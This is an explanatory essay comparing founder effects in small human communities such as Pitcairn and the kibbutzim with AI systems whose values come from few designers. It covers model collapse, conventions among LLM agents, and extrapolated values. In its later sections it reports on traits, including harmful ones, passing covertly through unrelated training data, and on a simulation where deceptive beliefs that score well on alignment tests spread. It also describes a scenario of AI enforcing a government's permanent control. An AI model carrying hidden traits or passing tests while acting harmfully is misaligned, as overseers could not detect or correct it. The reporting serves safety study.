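Pitcairn, in the South Pacific, had a much more violent start. Nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there in 1790 with six Polynesian men and about a dozen Polynesian women. The mutineers divided the land among themselves and gave the Polynesian men none. Years of killing followed, and others died from illness or accidents. By the end of 1800, John Adams was the only man left, with about ten women and twenty children.

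Adams had turned to religion, and he taught the children from the *Bounty*'s Bible and prayer book. British officers who visited in 1814 were astonished to find a devout and orderly village. The men who founded the settlement had not been known for being religious, so its religion came largely from the conversion of the one who happened to survive. A different survivor might have taught the children something else. The women passed on other parts of the culture, including Polynesian cooking, bark-cloth making and much of the local language, a mixture of English and Tahitian.

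The religion itself soon changed. In 1886 a Seventh-day Adventist missionary visited, and within a few years nearly everyone had joined his church, moved their day of rest to Saturday and stopped eating pork. A community of about a hundred people who all know one another can change its beliefs very quickly. Other early rules lasted better, including women's right to vote and compulsory schooling, which were part of a constitution the islanders adopted with a visiting British captain in 1838.

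Visitors' praise was not reliable evidence of how the islanders treated one another. In 2004 a court convicted six Pitcairn men of sexual offences against girls, and women described abuse that went back decades. Nobody can tell from such records whether the abuse was a legacy of the founding or began later.

### The kibbutzim

The founders of the kibbutzim, the communal villages of Israel, had a detailed plan. Ten men and two women from Eastern Europe started the first, Degania, in 1910. They and the founders of later kibbutzim believed in Jewish settlement of the land, manual labour, common property and equal shares for everyone, whatever their job. In most kibbutzim, children slept in a children's house, away from their parents. Eventually, about 270 kibbutzim housed more than 100,000 people.

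Parents increasingly wanted their children at home, and by the late 1990s children no longer slept in the children's houses. Equal pay lasted for several decades, but most kibbutzim abandoned it after a debt crisis in the 1980s lowered living standards and led many members to leave. By the 2010s about three quarters of kibbutzim paid people according to their jobs, including Degania, which made the change in 2007. Many of these kibbutzim still tax higher earners to support members who earn little, so a weaker form of the founders' equality remains.

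The economist Ran Abramitzky found that skilled and educated kibbutz members, who could earn more elsewhere, were the most likely to leave. He also found that richer kibbutzim kept more of their equality. When a kibbutz could offer everyone a good life, its most skilled members had less reason to leave.

The founders had also chosen communal life, whereas their children were born into it. If the founders' commitment to equality was two standard deviations above the average in the wider society, and their children took on half of that difference, the second generation would be only one standard deviation above average. A founding group whose members joined because they held an unusual value should expect this kind of decline, even if the group is large and its members teach their children well.

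### Entrenchment, wandering and loss

A founding value is entrenched if rules, habits or the kind of people who join a community keep it in place. It drifts if it changes by chance, with no pressure in any particular direction. It is lost if nobody still holds it or could teach it.

Entrenchment has the most support. It fits the rules about land and animals on Tristan da Cunha, votes for women on Pitcairn and the long influence of the American frontier. The values and practices that lasted were often shared by everyone at the start or protected by a rule, and they often suited people's later circumstances too.

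Random wandering is harder to find. Its clearest sign would be similar communities that changed in different directions for no apparent reason. The kibbutzim mostly changed in the same direction, but that is weak evidence against wandering, because villages that begin with full equality can only become less equal. Stronger evidence is that equal pay lasted for decades, then declined after a financial crisis, and declined least in the richer villages. Pitcairn's religion is the best example of chance, because it depended on who survived and which missionary came. But the island has had only nine or ten generations since its founding. Under random copying, even a constant population of 20 would lose only about 40% of its variety in that time.

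None of the three communities clearly lost a value the way a small population might lose a hard skill. Members of some kibbutzim knew what equal pay was, argued about it and voted to end it, while other kibbutzim kept it. People who had slept in the children's houses when they were young could describe them in detail when they decided to raise their own children differently. Providence Island's Puritans also gave up values they still understood. A community can give up its founders' values without forgetting them, and having more people to teach those values would not necessarily have preserved them.

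### The communities that disappeared

Tristan da Cunha, Pitcairn and the kibbutzim are well known partly because they survived. Many planned communities did not survive. New Harmony, the cooperative village that the reformer Robert Owen started in Indiana in 1825, broke up after about two years. Spain captured the Providence Island colony in 1641. Other groups merged into larger societies, and their descendants may not know that the founders had distinctive values.

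Studying only the communities that survived can make founders look more influential than they were. Suppose that 50 of 100 new communities keep their founders' values, and that 60% of those survive but only 20% of the other 50 do. Of the 40 survivors, 30 will have kept the founders' values. A historian who studied only the survivors would conclude that founding values last in three quarters of communities, when they last in half.

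Looking only at surviving communities can also lead us to underestimate how often founders' values last, because keeping a founding value can destroy a community. The Shakers, a Christian sect that reached America in 1774, required celibacy and depended on converts and adopted children. They kept the rule and have almost died out. A fair estimate would have to start with a list of communities made when they were founded, before anyone knew which would survive.

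## Do AI models trained on a narrow source drift or lose content?

Researchers can rerun a chain of AI models, in which each learns from the one before, as often as they like from the same starting point, but they can't rerun the history of Pitcairn to see whether its religion would have turned out differently. Most of this work uses large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which word comes next. LLMs can also write text, and developers increasingly train new models partly on text written by older ones.

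### Training on a predecessor's output

Model collapse is a loss of content that can occur when each generation of models trains on the output of the last. The best-known account of it is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). Rare content disappears first, and later models produce output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

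Shumailov and colleagues name three reasons why models trained on other models' output lose content. A model may be too simple to represent its data, the training procedure may fit the data badly, and any finite sample leaves things out. The last is drift. *RAG Collapse* (2026) compares it to rolling a die ten times and then reweighting the die to match the results. If no 2 came up, the die will never show a 2 again.

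If each model reproduced the frequencies in its training data exactly, the process would be the neutral model without innovation, with examples in the data in place of people. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, as in the neutral model, the process would end with a single item repeated forever, and each item's chance of being the one that remains would equal its starting share. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024), a paper on image generators, draws the same parallel with genetic drift.

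Drift of this kind is slow when the data are plentiful. With a million examples per generation, variety would take about 690,000 generations to halve, although items rarer than one in a million could disappear in a single generation. If a chain with that much data narrows noticeably within ten generations, most of the narrowing must come from the other two causes or from some bias in how the models generate text.

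The 2024 language experiment had such a bias. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for each passage, and trained the next generation on those continuations. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and so favours common phrases. Later generations wrote more of what the original model rated as likely, along with some errors that it would never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with revival architecture. The next generation wrote about a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the fifth about something translated into more than 100 languages.

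### How much original data is enough?

Shumailov and colleagues also ran a version that kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and performance fell only slightly. The comparison is imperfect because these models also made twice as many passes through their data, but later work supports the result. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if synthetic (model-generated) data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable only when models train on synthetic data alone. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that complete replacement leads to collapse in a simplified mathematical setting, and argues that even 1% of real data changes the outcome.

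The neutral model shows why even a little original data can help. Suppose each generation trains on 1,000 examples, 10 of which come fresh from the original source. Any item lost by chance can then return, so no loss is permanent. The probability that two random examples differ settles at about 95% of its original value, whereas without the 10 fresh examples it would eventually fall to zero. A little migration protects variety in a small human population for the same reason.

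Some theoretical results look much worse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. It also cites a 2025 complaint that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures, which explains part of the disagreement. A model can stop improving without losing anything it already had, so the 0.1% result is compatible with the finding that real data prevent a steady decline.

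Experiments at larger scale are more encouraging, though they cover fewer generations. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale training on synthetic text need not make a model worse, and that the right kind, mixed with natural text, can bring substantial benefits even though the range of word sequences shrinks. But textbook-style synthetic text produced some of the patterns of collapse.

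Average performance can also hide losses. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested a version of Meta's Llama 3 on school mathematics problems after further training on accumulated synthetic data. Skills that were already strong tended to improve, while weaker ones deteriorated. This resembles the loss of rare variants in a founding group, but it is systematic, since the weakest skills decline most.

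The remedies also depend on knowing which data are original. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that existing methods assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the data, or has reliable labels. A developer who collects unlabelled text from the web may have none of these.

### Models that retell one another's text

If several chains start from the same source, they should grow less alike if the change is due to drift, which is random, but end up similar if it is due to a bias the models share.

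*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports the second pattern. Over ten generations, five runs with different random starting conditions converged until they differed from one another less than half as much as at the start. All five favoured subject-verb-object word order, regular word forms and a smaller set of grammatical constructions. Filtering the text for quality slowed the convergence. The paper suggests that the shared result reveals the model's built-in expectations about language, much as repeated retelling reveals people's.

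A model can also distort a text without retraining. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave a model a human-written text, passed the model's version to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this 50 times. They used 20 starting texts, ran each chain five times, and tried several models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. They told the models to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it.

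Perez and colleagues then compared each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length at the start and end of its chain. If texts that start 10 points apart in difficulty end only 1 point apart, they have been drawn toward a particular level, and the starting text hardly matters. The chains often converged in this way, as the theory of cultural attractors predicts for people. Attraction was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions left the model more freedom. Biases too small to notice in one retelling could add up over many.

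Further training could change how strong an attractor is and where it lies. The end point therefore depends partly on developers' choices, whether or not they intended it.

Convergence is rarely complete. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini rewrote 450 paragraphs 50 times each. Whole paragraphs seldom recurred word for word, but individual sentences often did. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes earlier work in which repeatedly rewritten text could settle, alternate between forms or keep changing, depending on the instructions and on how each output was fed into the next step. Most of these experiments used models now several generations old, and none tracked a moral principle through a chain.

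### Conventions in groups of models

The role of chance is clearer when models have to agree on something arbitrary. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired copies each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw a record of its last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a wider group.

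The whole population still settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that showed no detectable preference on their first move, because a preference appeared once they had a history to respond to. For example, copies of Llama 3.1 chose M and Q almost equally often on their first move. But a copy that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

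Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a rival letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn the established convention ranged from 2%, equivalent to one agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker convention without any such agents.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that these conventions are spontaneous in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They argue that a rule in the game's code makes repeated matches likely, and that the models' training data probably included descriptions of such games. When they described the game to 14 models, most classified it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move.

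In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the models played as if each had a single partner. If every pair kept its first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. They also note that the critique does not explain why a small minority can reverse a convention or why different models favour different letters. This is a good answer on the choice of letter, but it is less decisive on whether the models' skill at coordinating comes from their training data, which neither side can fully inspect.

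### Chance in small groups, bias in large ones

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, separates drift from bias by varying group size. Copies of GPT-4o chose between "Dog" and "Cat" as a name for the same thing, with no reward for agreeing. The winning name varied from run to run in groups of 8, but "Cat" won consistently in groups of 800.

Tanaka explains this with a simple model. Each agent has a probability of saying each word, and a listener moves its own probabilities part of the way towards what it hears. The chance that a slightly favoured word takes over is about

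1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α))

where N is the number of agents, m is the number of words in each message, h is the strength of the bias and α is how far a listener moves. Suppose that messages contain one word, listeners move halfway, and an otherwise neutral speaker says "Cat" 50.5% of the time (so h is 0.02).

| Agents | Chance that "Cat" takes over |
|---|---|
| 8 | 58% |
| 24 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 800 | practically 100% |

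The same relationship holds for a slightly preferred value in a human population. Tanaka also tested the predictions about speed with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. As predicted, the number of interactions needed for agreement grew roughly as the square of the number of agents.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found a similar shift with four other combinations of model and game rules, including a version of GPT-4o that earned points for matching. They measured each model's choice probabilities and used them to simulate groups too large to run directly. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was 2 for one model and pair of words, and about 10,000 for another. The chosen word was not always the one individual agents preferred. Single copies of one Llama model favoured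 "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

A larger group of identical models therefore gives less protection than a larger group of people. It reduces the role of chance, but it adds no new points of view and can let a slight shared bias determine the outcome. Also, no word in these games is inherently better than another. Chance would matter much less if the models had strong reasons to prefer one value over another.

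### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also inherit a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with about 12% before. Harmful tendencies could pass on the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

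The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different models. Cloud and colleagues explain this mathematically. If two models start with the same internal settings, a small step of training one on the other's output tends to make it more like the other, whatever the output is about. A model can therefore inherit more from a closely related model than anyone intends, which is the opposite of losing content. People who check only the visible content of the data may not notice what has passed on.

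### Simulated beliefs and alignment tests

Two simulations from 2026 apply evolutionary ideas to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values their developers intend. Their results follow from their assumptions, and neither involved training an AI model.

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) treats each AI system as a bundle of beliefs. Each belief has a true value (its effect on the world) and a signal (how good it looks on an alignment test). Systems with better test scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm.

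If signals and true values are unrelated, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start, meaning they look good but are harmful. In the simplest simulation, that share rose to 35% on average, because any belief that looked good scored well on the test, whether it was helpful or harmful. When signals matched true values perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained. Between these extremes, a harmful belief could also spread by chance, because successors copied all of a successful system's beliefs, not just the ones that scored well.

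The result was more alarming in a version with separate clusters of helpful, neutral and deceptive beliefs. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end. Part of that increase is probably an artefact, because the neutral cluster's average value was barely above zero, so some of its beliefs would also count as deceptive.

Eicher then allowed mutation, which replaced some inherited beliefs with new ones. Under strong selection the average test score rose from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value stayed slightly below zero. Better evaluators reduced the share of deceptive beliefs but also lowered test scores. Only combining better evaluators, mutation, and tests that adapted to common harmful beliefs improved true value and reduced deception without lowering the scores. The danger in this simulation comes mainly from selecting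 for the wrong thing, so a broader set of starting beliefs would not remove it.

### Simulated assistants and a central constitution

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point in a 60-dimensional space. These values shift towards those of neighbours, towards whatever suits current social conditions, and towards the assistant's picture of the person, which is always somewhat out of date. They also change slightly at random.

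The main result is that assistants hold people back when conditions change. If conditions move steadily, a person's values trail behind them by a distance proportional to

(α + λ) / (λw)

Here α is the assistant's influence, λ is how quickly it updates its picture and w is how quickly the person learns from experience. With the paper's standard settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the lag is twice what it would be without an assistant. With α raised to 0.5, it is six times what it would be without one. The lag shrinks if the assistant updates faster. Any lag is a loss in the simulation because the best values are defined as those that suit current conditions, but someone resisting an unjust society would dispute that definition.

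In one extension, the assistants also learn from one another. If they learn from one another much faster than from their users, they become alike and stop matching those users, even when the users have no contact with each other.

Another extension adds a constitution, a fixed set of values written by the developer that pulls on every assistant. Suppose two groups have no contact and live in conditions that suit opposite values, +1 and −1. The constitution is set at 0 and pulls on the assistants as strongly as their users do. Under the standard settings, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. With an assistant influence of 0.5, they end up at about +0.17 and −0.17. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a developer's values could make a society more uniform even if its members never influenced one another directly.

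This is the closest of these models to a small group setting values for everyone, but the narrowing doesn't depend on the group's size. A constitution written by a million people would pull just as strongly as one written by five developers, though possibly towards a different point. The constitution also can't drift or lose content, because it is fixed in the equations.

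## Where does the comparison with AI value-setting break down?

Each generation in a colony must learn its songs, skills and norms again from whoever happens to be nearby. An AI that takes its values from a few designers need not relearn them this way. It differs from a colony in at least six respects. Some of these make relying on a small group safer than the comparison suggests, and others make it more dangerous.

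### Exact copies

In Henrich's model of lost skills, the probability that a learner matches the teacher exactly is zero. A trained AI, by contrast, consists largely of a long list of numbers, called weights. A computer can copy that list without error, so the thousandth copy has the same values as the first.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought, describes how a dominant government could use AI to make a constitution last indefinitely. The government would train an AI to enforce the constitution, give it control of police and military machines, and store copies in several places. As the working AIs learned and changed, officials could restart the original to check that the others still had the same goals. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

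Copying an AI exactly would keep its values from drifting or decaying, which makes a small group a safer source for an AI's values than for a colony's culture. But a copy is no more capable than the original, so developers who want a better AI usually train a new one. They then have to teach it the old values, and the losses seen in chains of language models become possible again. Developers could run the original again to look for such losses, but it could detect them only as far as it understood its more capable successor.

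Exact copying also preserves the founders' mistakes. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better views. Forethought suspects that moral progress may work the same way. If people could choose the values of every AI and every child they created, they might unintentionally lose this source of change. Exact copies of the kibbutz founders would probably have kept the children's houses, but the members who had slept in them decided to raise their own children differently.

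But variation doesn't correct mistakes by itself. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of dropping a particular mistake the founders made and a 1% chance of dropping a particular thing they got right. After 100 generations, each has a 63% chance of being gone. Variation improves skills in Henrich's model only because learners can see who does best and copy that person. So how much a society loses by copying its founders exactly depends on whether anyone can tell a better value from a worse one.

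### Reasoning from a starting point

An AI that extrapolated its designers' wishes would reason from them instead of copying them, so a flaw in those wishes could shrink or grow as the AI reasoned.

Suppose two founders, Anna and Ben, each divide 100 points between wild nature and human art according to how much they value them. Anna gives nature 49 points and Ben gives it 51. They then reflect over several rounds. In a converging process, the best arguments support giving nature 60 points, and each round moves a person half the remaining distance to 60. In a diverging process, people more readily accept arguments that suit their leanings, so each round increases their distance from an even split by 20%. The table shows how many points each gives to nature.

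| Rounds of reflection | Anna, converging | Ben, converging | Anna, diverging | Ben, diverging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 51 | 49 | 51 |
| 5 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 43.8 | 56.2 |
| 20 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 11.7 | 88.3 |

If reflection converges, an AI could extrapolate from either founder's values and reach the same answer, so starting from a small group loses nothing. If it diverges, a 2-point difference between founders grows to 77 points, and the result depends almost entirely on which founder was chosen. A larger sample then only delays the problem. The average of 20 random founders typically misses the population's average by 0.22 standard deviations, and the average of 1,000 misses it by about 0.03. But if the error grows by 20% with each round of reflection, the larger group is as far off after 11 rounds as the smaller one was at the start.

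Nobody knows which process real reflection resembles. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives some reasons to expect convergence. People may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for instance, only because they expect different consequences, and a very capable AI could help settle what those would be. It could also point out errors in people's reasoning that they would recognise as soon as they saw them.

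But Forethought doubts that this would be enough. People with very different values agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement could end once everyone has plenty of them. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move apart as they do more. Two walkers who leave the same spot are still close together after 10 metres whichever way they go, but they can be far apart after 100 miles. Even if their directions differ by only one degree, they end up nearly two miles apart.

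Even close agreement on principles leaves many questions open. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or machine produce them most efficiently. They would also have to decide how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuition versus simple principles.

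The order in which people learn things may affect their values too. *On the limits of idealized values* considers a person who will eventually read every book and have every experience, but who might end up with different values if the order were different. The essay also allows that most orders may lead to similar values, and suggests, for example, that few people's ideal selves would want to fill the universe with helium.

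Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. A person's extrapolated wishes can become unpredictable, which he called "spread", and he thought that extrapolating their wish to be a better person could increase or reduce it. For example, someone torn between moving to Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably choose Australia if they were nicer, which would reduce the spread. He wanted the AI to leave open any decision it could not predict, and to call a programmer or shut down safely if the whole process became too chaotic.

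These precautions work less well with a narrow base. Anna's path in the diverging process is perfectly predictable, so it has no spread. If she is the only person in the base, nobody disagrees with her. Small groups of friends have a milder form of the same problem. If 80% of humanity would endorse a plan on reflection, a group equivalent to five independent draws has a 33% chance of endorsing it unanimously, compared with 1% for 20 draws. So an AI that acts only where people agree would find agreement too often.

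### Knowing a value without holding it

Unlike settlers, designers can read about values they don't hold, and an AI could describe every value on record and simulate long arguments with the people who hold them. This is the main reason a small group of designers is a safer source of values than a founding population, and the argument for extrapolating only the designers' values depends on it.

Knowing about a value is different from endorsing it, though. An atheist historian may understand why pilgrims walk barefoot to a shrine without wanting to join them. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs always motivate people. Internalists think that anyone who really believes stealing is wrong will be at least somewhat more reluctant to steal, while externalists think a person could believe it and not care. Forethought points out that either view raises a problem. If internalists are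 right, people may avoid learning moral facts that would move them to act against their own interests, and if externalists are right, people may learn those facts and carry on as before.

Suppose a small community reveres a mountain and wants nobody to mine it, and none of the designers shares this feeling. The designers' extrapolated selves, having learned everything about the feeling, might come to revere the mountain too. They might feel no reverence but still protect the mountain for the community's sake. Or they might decide that the reverence rests on a mistake, and that the community would give it up after enough thought.

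What the designers do depends on how they care about other people. Designers who want everyone to be healthy, comfortable and free might mine the mountain to pay for an excellent community hospital, while designers who want people to have what those people would want on reflection would probably leave it alone. Forethought draws a similar distinction between wanting particular things one believes are good and wanting whatever turns out to be good. Only someone who wanted whatever turns out to be good would change what they were aiming for on learning that something else was better.

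Caring designers would therefore plausibly restore the missing values if they respect wishes they don't share. This makes a small group more workable, because it needs one fairly common attitude instead of thousands of rare values. If a third of people have this respect, 20 randomly chosen founders would all lack it only about once in 3,300 cases. But one or two respectful founders might not be able to decide the outcome.

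This kind of protection also lasts only as long as somebody still reveres the mountain and the designers' extrapolated selves consider that reverence genuine. If the community's children grew up without that reverence, designers who had protected the mountain only for the parents' sake would have no reason to continue. If the community belonged to the base, its reverence would count directly, whatever the designers thought of it.

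Forethought doubts that most people would accept what their wiser selves recommended. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner might suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead them to give the money to strangers, yet still buy the present. Explanations may not help much, since some ideas take more background than a person can absorb. Forethought's example is explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Extrapolation is meant to give people the background they lack, but the designers must first agree to be bound by the result.

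The ancient Greeks in Arbital's example might build a machine to extrapolate their volition, look at the future it recommends, and be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They would know what had replaced the missing value and reject it. But if they refused to look, they might miss a programming error that was about to destroy them. One compromise Arbital suggests is to let a single person look at the result and answer only yes or no.

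It is also hard to tell when learning has improved a person. *On the limits of idealized values* describes an imaginary novel that contains no falsehoods and turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this might consider the book brainwashing, but would consider it a revelation after reading it. Nearly any process that changes people's values can produce people who approve of the change. The designers' extrapolated selves might therefore be entirely satisfied with their values and still lack something important.

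### Who is best at having values?

Henrich's model of lost skills requires that learners can tell whom to copy from results, such as whether a hunter brings home meat or an arrow flies straight. It is much less clear what results would show that one person's values are better than another's.

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, values can be better or worse and somebody may have the best ones, but learners would have to recognise that person. Forethought argues that if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very strange, so learners who judged teachers by their current standards would often choose the wrong one.

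History is a poor guide to who was right, because people judge past moral changes by the values those changes produced. Forethought illustrates this with total utilitarians, who want as much total happiness as possible. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the United States would now have over a billion people. By a total utilitarian's standard, the shift to smaller families may therefore have been an enormous loss, though most people don't see it that way.

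Anti-realists think there are no moral truths of this kind. On one common anti-realist view, what is valuable for a person is whatever an ideal version of that person would want. Anna and Ben could then each have better or worse values by their own standards, but they would have no shared scale on which one was the master and the other the apprentice.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, quotes Yudkowsky on why goals are harder to correct than beliefs. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so reality "hits back", but nothing similar happens to someone with the wrong goals. Yudkowsky was writing about AIs, and Carlsmith asks why the same would not apply to people, whose minds are also full of conflicting impulses that they could resolve in many ways.

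Under either view, we can partly test a person's values by checking whether they depend on factual mistakes or contradict one another. Suppose someone thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but acceptable to buy the suit instead of saving a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. They must give up at least one of these three beliefs to be consistent. Consistency doesn't determine which one, so two people could reach opposite conclusions and both pass the test.

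Arbital compares extrapolation to an experiment that settles a dispute between scientists. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on how to measure it, and they can trust the method because electrons have a mass and measurements reflect it. A moral realist can hope that reflection on moral questions works the same way. For an anti-realist, there is no separate answer to check the method against, so the choice of method partly determines the result.

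In Henrich's formula, large groups have no advantage unless learners can see which teachers are more skilled. If learners pick a teacher at random, average skill changes by −α + 0.577β per generation, so a skill with a difficulty of 8 declines by 7.42β whether the group has 20 people or 20 million. The claim that demanding content decays in small groups therefore applies much less well to values than to tools.

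The comparison applies better to the skills people need to act on their values, such as ending a feud or noticing that an unfamiliar animal is in pain, because other people can often see who does these things well. But an AI can learn such skills from the whole written record, so it might have them however few people designed it. In this respect, relying on a small group of designers is safer than the comparison suggests. The lack of an agreed ranking for values is dangerous in another way, because people who thought the designers' values were wrong could not point to a result that everyone would accept as better. Developers can test an AI's values, but they choose what counts as a good score.

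### Rivals and migrants

The Polar Inuit recovered the kayak because other Inuit still built kayaks and eventually visited them. Most founding populations leave a larger population behind, and later contact can restore what the founders lacked. Rivals can also limit the damage from a bad founding, and Hanson fears humanity is losing that protection. A single dominant AI might have no rivals and no outside population to restore what its founders lacked.

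Forethought argues that such a position could last. Competition between countries and ideologies has driven much of history's change, and a world government or an all-powerful company would face none. A dictator would never have to defend their moral views against an opponent. New inventions, which have often destabilized those in power, would become rarer as people discovered most of what there is to discover.

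People who hold power temporarily could also extend it. A government able to secure its position for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. Ten such steps would cover more than 10,000 years. If each step had a 95% chance of success, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about 60%.

None of this is certain. Several countries might keep powerful AIs of their own. Even then, competition might weaken if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Distant star systems, for example, might be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first kept them forever.

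If an AI took its values from a small group, the rest of humanity would also still exist, at least at first. Billions of people would hold the missing values, and they would be easier to reach than the mainland is from most islands. Designers could build in the equivalent of migration by making the AI regularly consult outsiders and take their objections seriously. Visitors can arrive on an island whether or not its inhabitants want them, but a dominant AI would let outsiders change it only if its own values gave it a reason to. Forethought notes that in the past, many unjustly treated groups won better treatment through protest, strikes and persuasion. People with no power over the AI could not make it listen that way.

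People with rare values would also lose the chance to bargain. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought considers a future where most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society and a minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought hopes that such trades could lead to a very good future even if only one person in a million held the right values and wanted to act on them. A base of 1,000 random people would have a 99.9% chance of including nobody with those values.

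Having no rivals can help a founding group keep its values. Competition can force societies to abandon values that put them at a disadvantage, and Forethought considers it a danger that evolutionary pressure, rather than anyone's choice, might determine the future. A dominant AI could stay generous where a generous colony might lose to ruthless neighbours. But the lack of rivals also makes it harder to add values the group is missing.

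### One idiosyncrasy everywhere

An unusual founding usually affects only the founders' descendants. The high-cholesterol variant that became common among the Lancaster Amish remained rare in Europe. Suppose 100 colonies each start with 20 random people. Each colony has an 82% chance of lacking a value held by 1% of the source population, but the chance that all 100 lack it is about two in a billion. If a single AI with 20 designers shapes the whole future, the future has the same 82% chance of starting without that value.

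A powerful AI might also pursue its values much further than any colony could. In *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values*, AI Impacts describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty today. If they had far more control over the world, the utilitarian might replace people with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a terrible loss. AI Impacts also offers a counterargument, that people might largely agree after extensive reflection.

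Carlsmith asks whether people would be "paperclippers" to one another, like the AI in the standard example that turns the universe into paperclips. Negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, agree with classical utilitarians about most everyday choices. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would try to fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Standards that agree about familiar cases can disagree about unfamiliar ones, and a powerful AI searches far beyond the familiar cases for whatever scores highest.

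How much a small difference in values matters depends on whether each extra unit of a good is worth as much as the last. Suppose that, before any reflection, Anna and Ben each have an AI divide the world's resources between nature and art. Ben gives nature 51 points and art 49, while Anna slightly favors art. If extra units keep their full value, Anna's AI spends everything on art and Ben's spends everything on nature. The two worlds have nothing in common, but Ben would still rate Anna's world 96% as good as his own. If extra units are worth less and less, the AIs may choose almost identical worlds.

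The loss can be total when a value is missing altogether. Suppose Ben thinks a world is worthless unless it has both nature and art. A third founder, Clara, cares nothing for nature, so her AI uses all its resources for art and leaves Ben with a world he considers worthless. A small founding group is quite likely to have this kind of gap. In a passage Carlsmith discusses, Yudkowsky gives another example of a missing value. If an AI valued everything people care about except avoiding boredom, it might repeat one excellent experience forever.

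*Formalizing the fragility of values* similarly finds that small changes to values can have small effects, while reversing a single sign can produce the worst possible outcome. But its example has only two goods, far too few to represent everything a powerful AI might consider, and standards that look nearly identical in a simple example might diverge in other situations. Carlsmith thinks the argument for fragility needs a better account of when and why they diverge. He also expects that a great many people would create a much better future than one full of paperclips.

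Taking an AI's values from a large group has its own danger, which Thomas Cederborg identified and a 2023 note on Arbital's page accepts. Suppose people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a random person becomes dictator. Say a wonderful future is worth 1 and no future is worth 0. If 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100, and the rest would create a wonderful future, the average outcome under a random dictator is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than no future. The other 99% might then concede almost everything to the 1% to avoid that risk.

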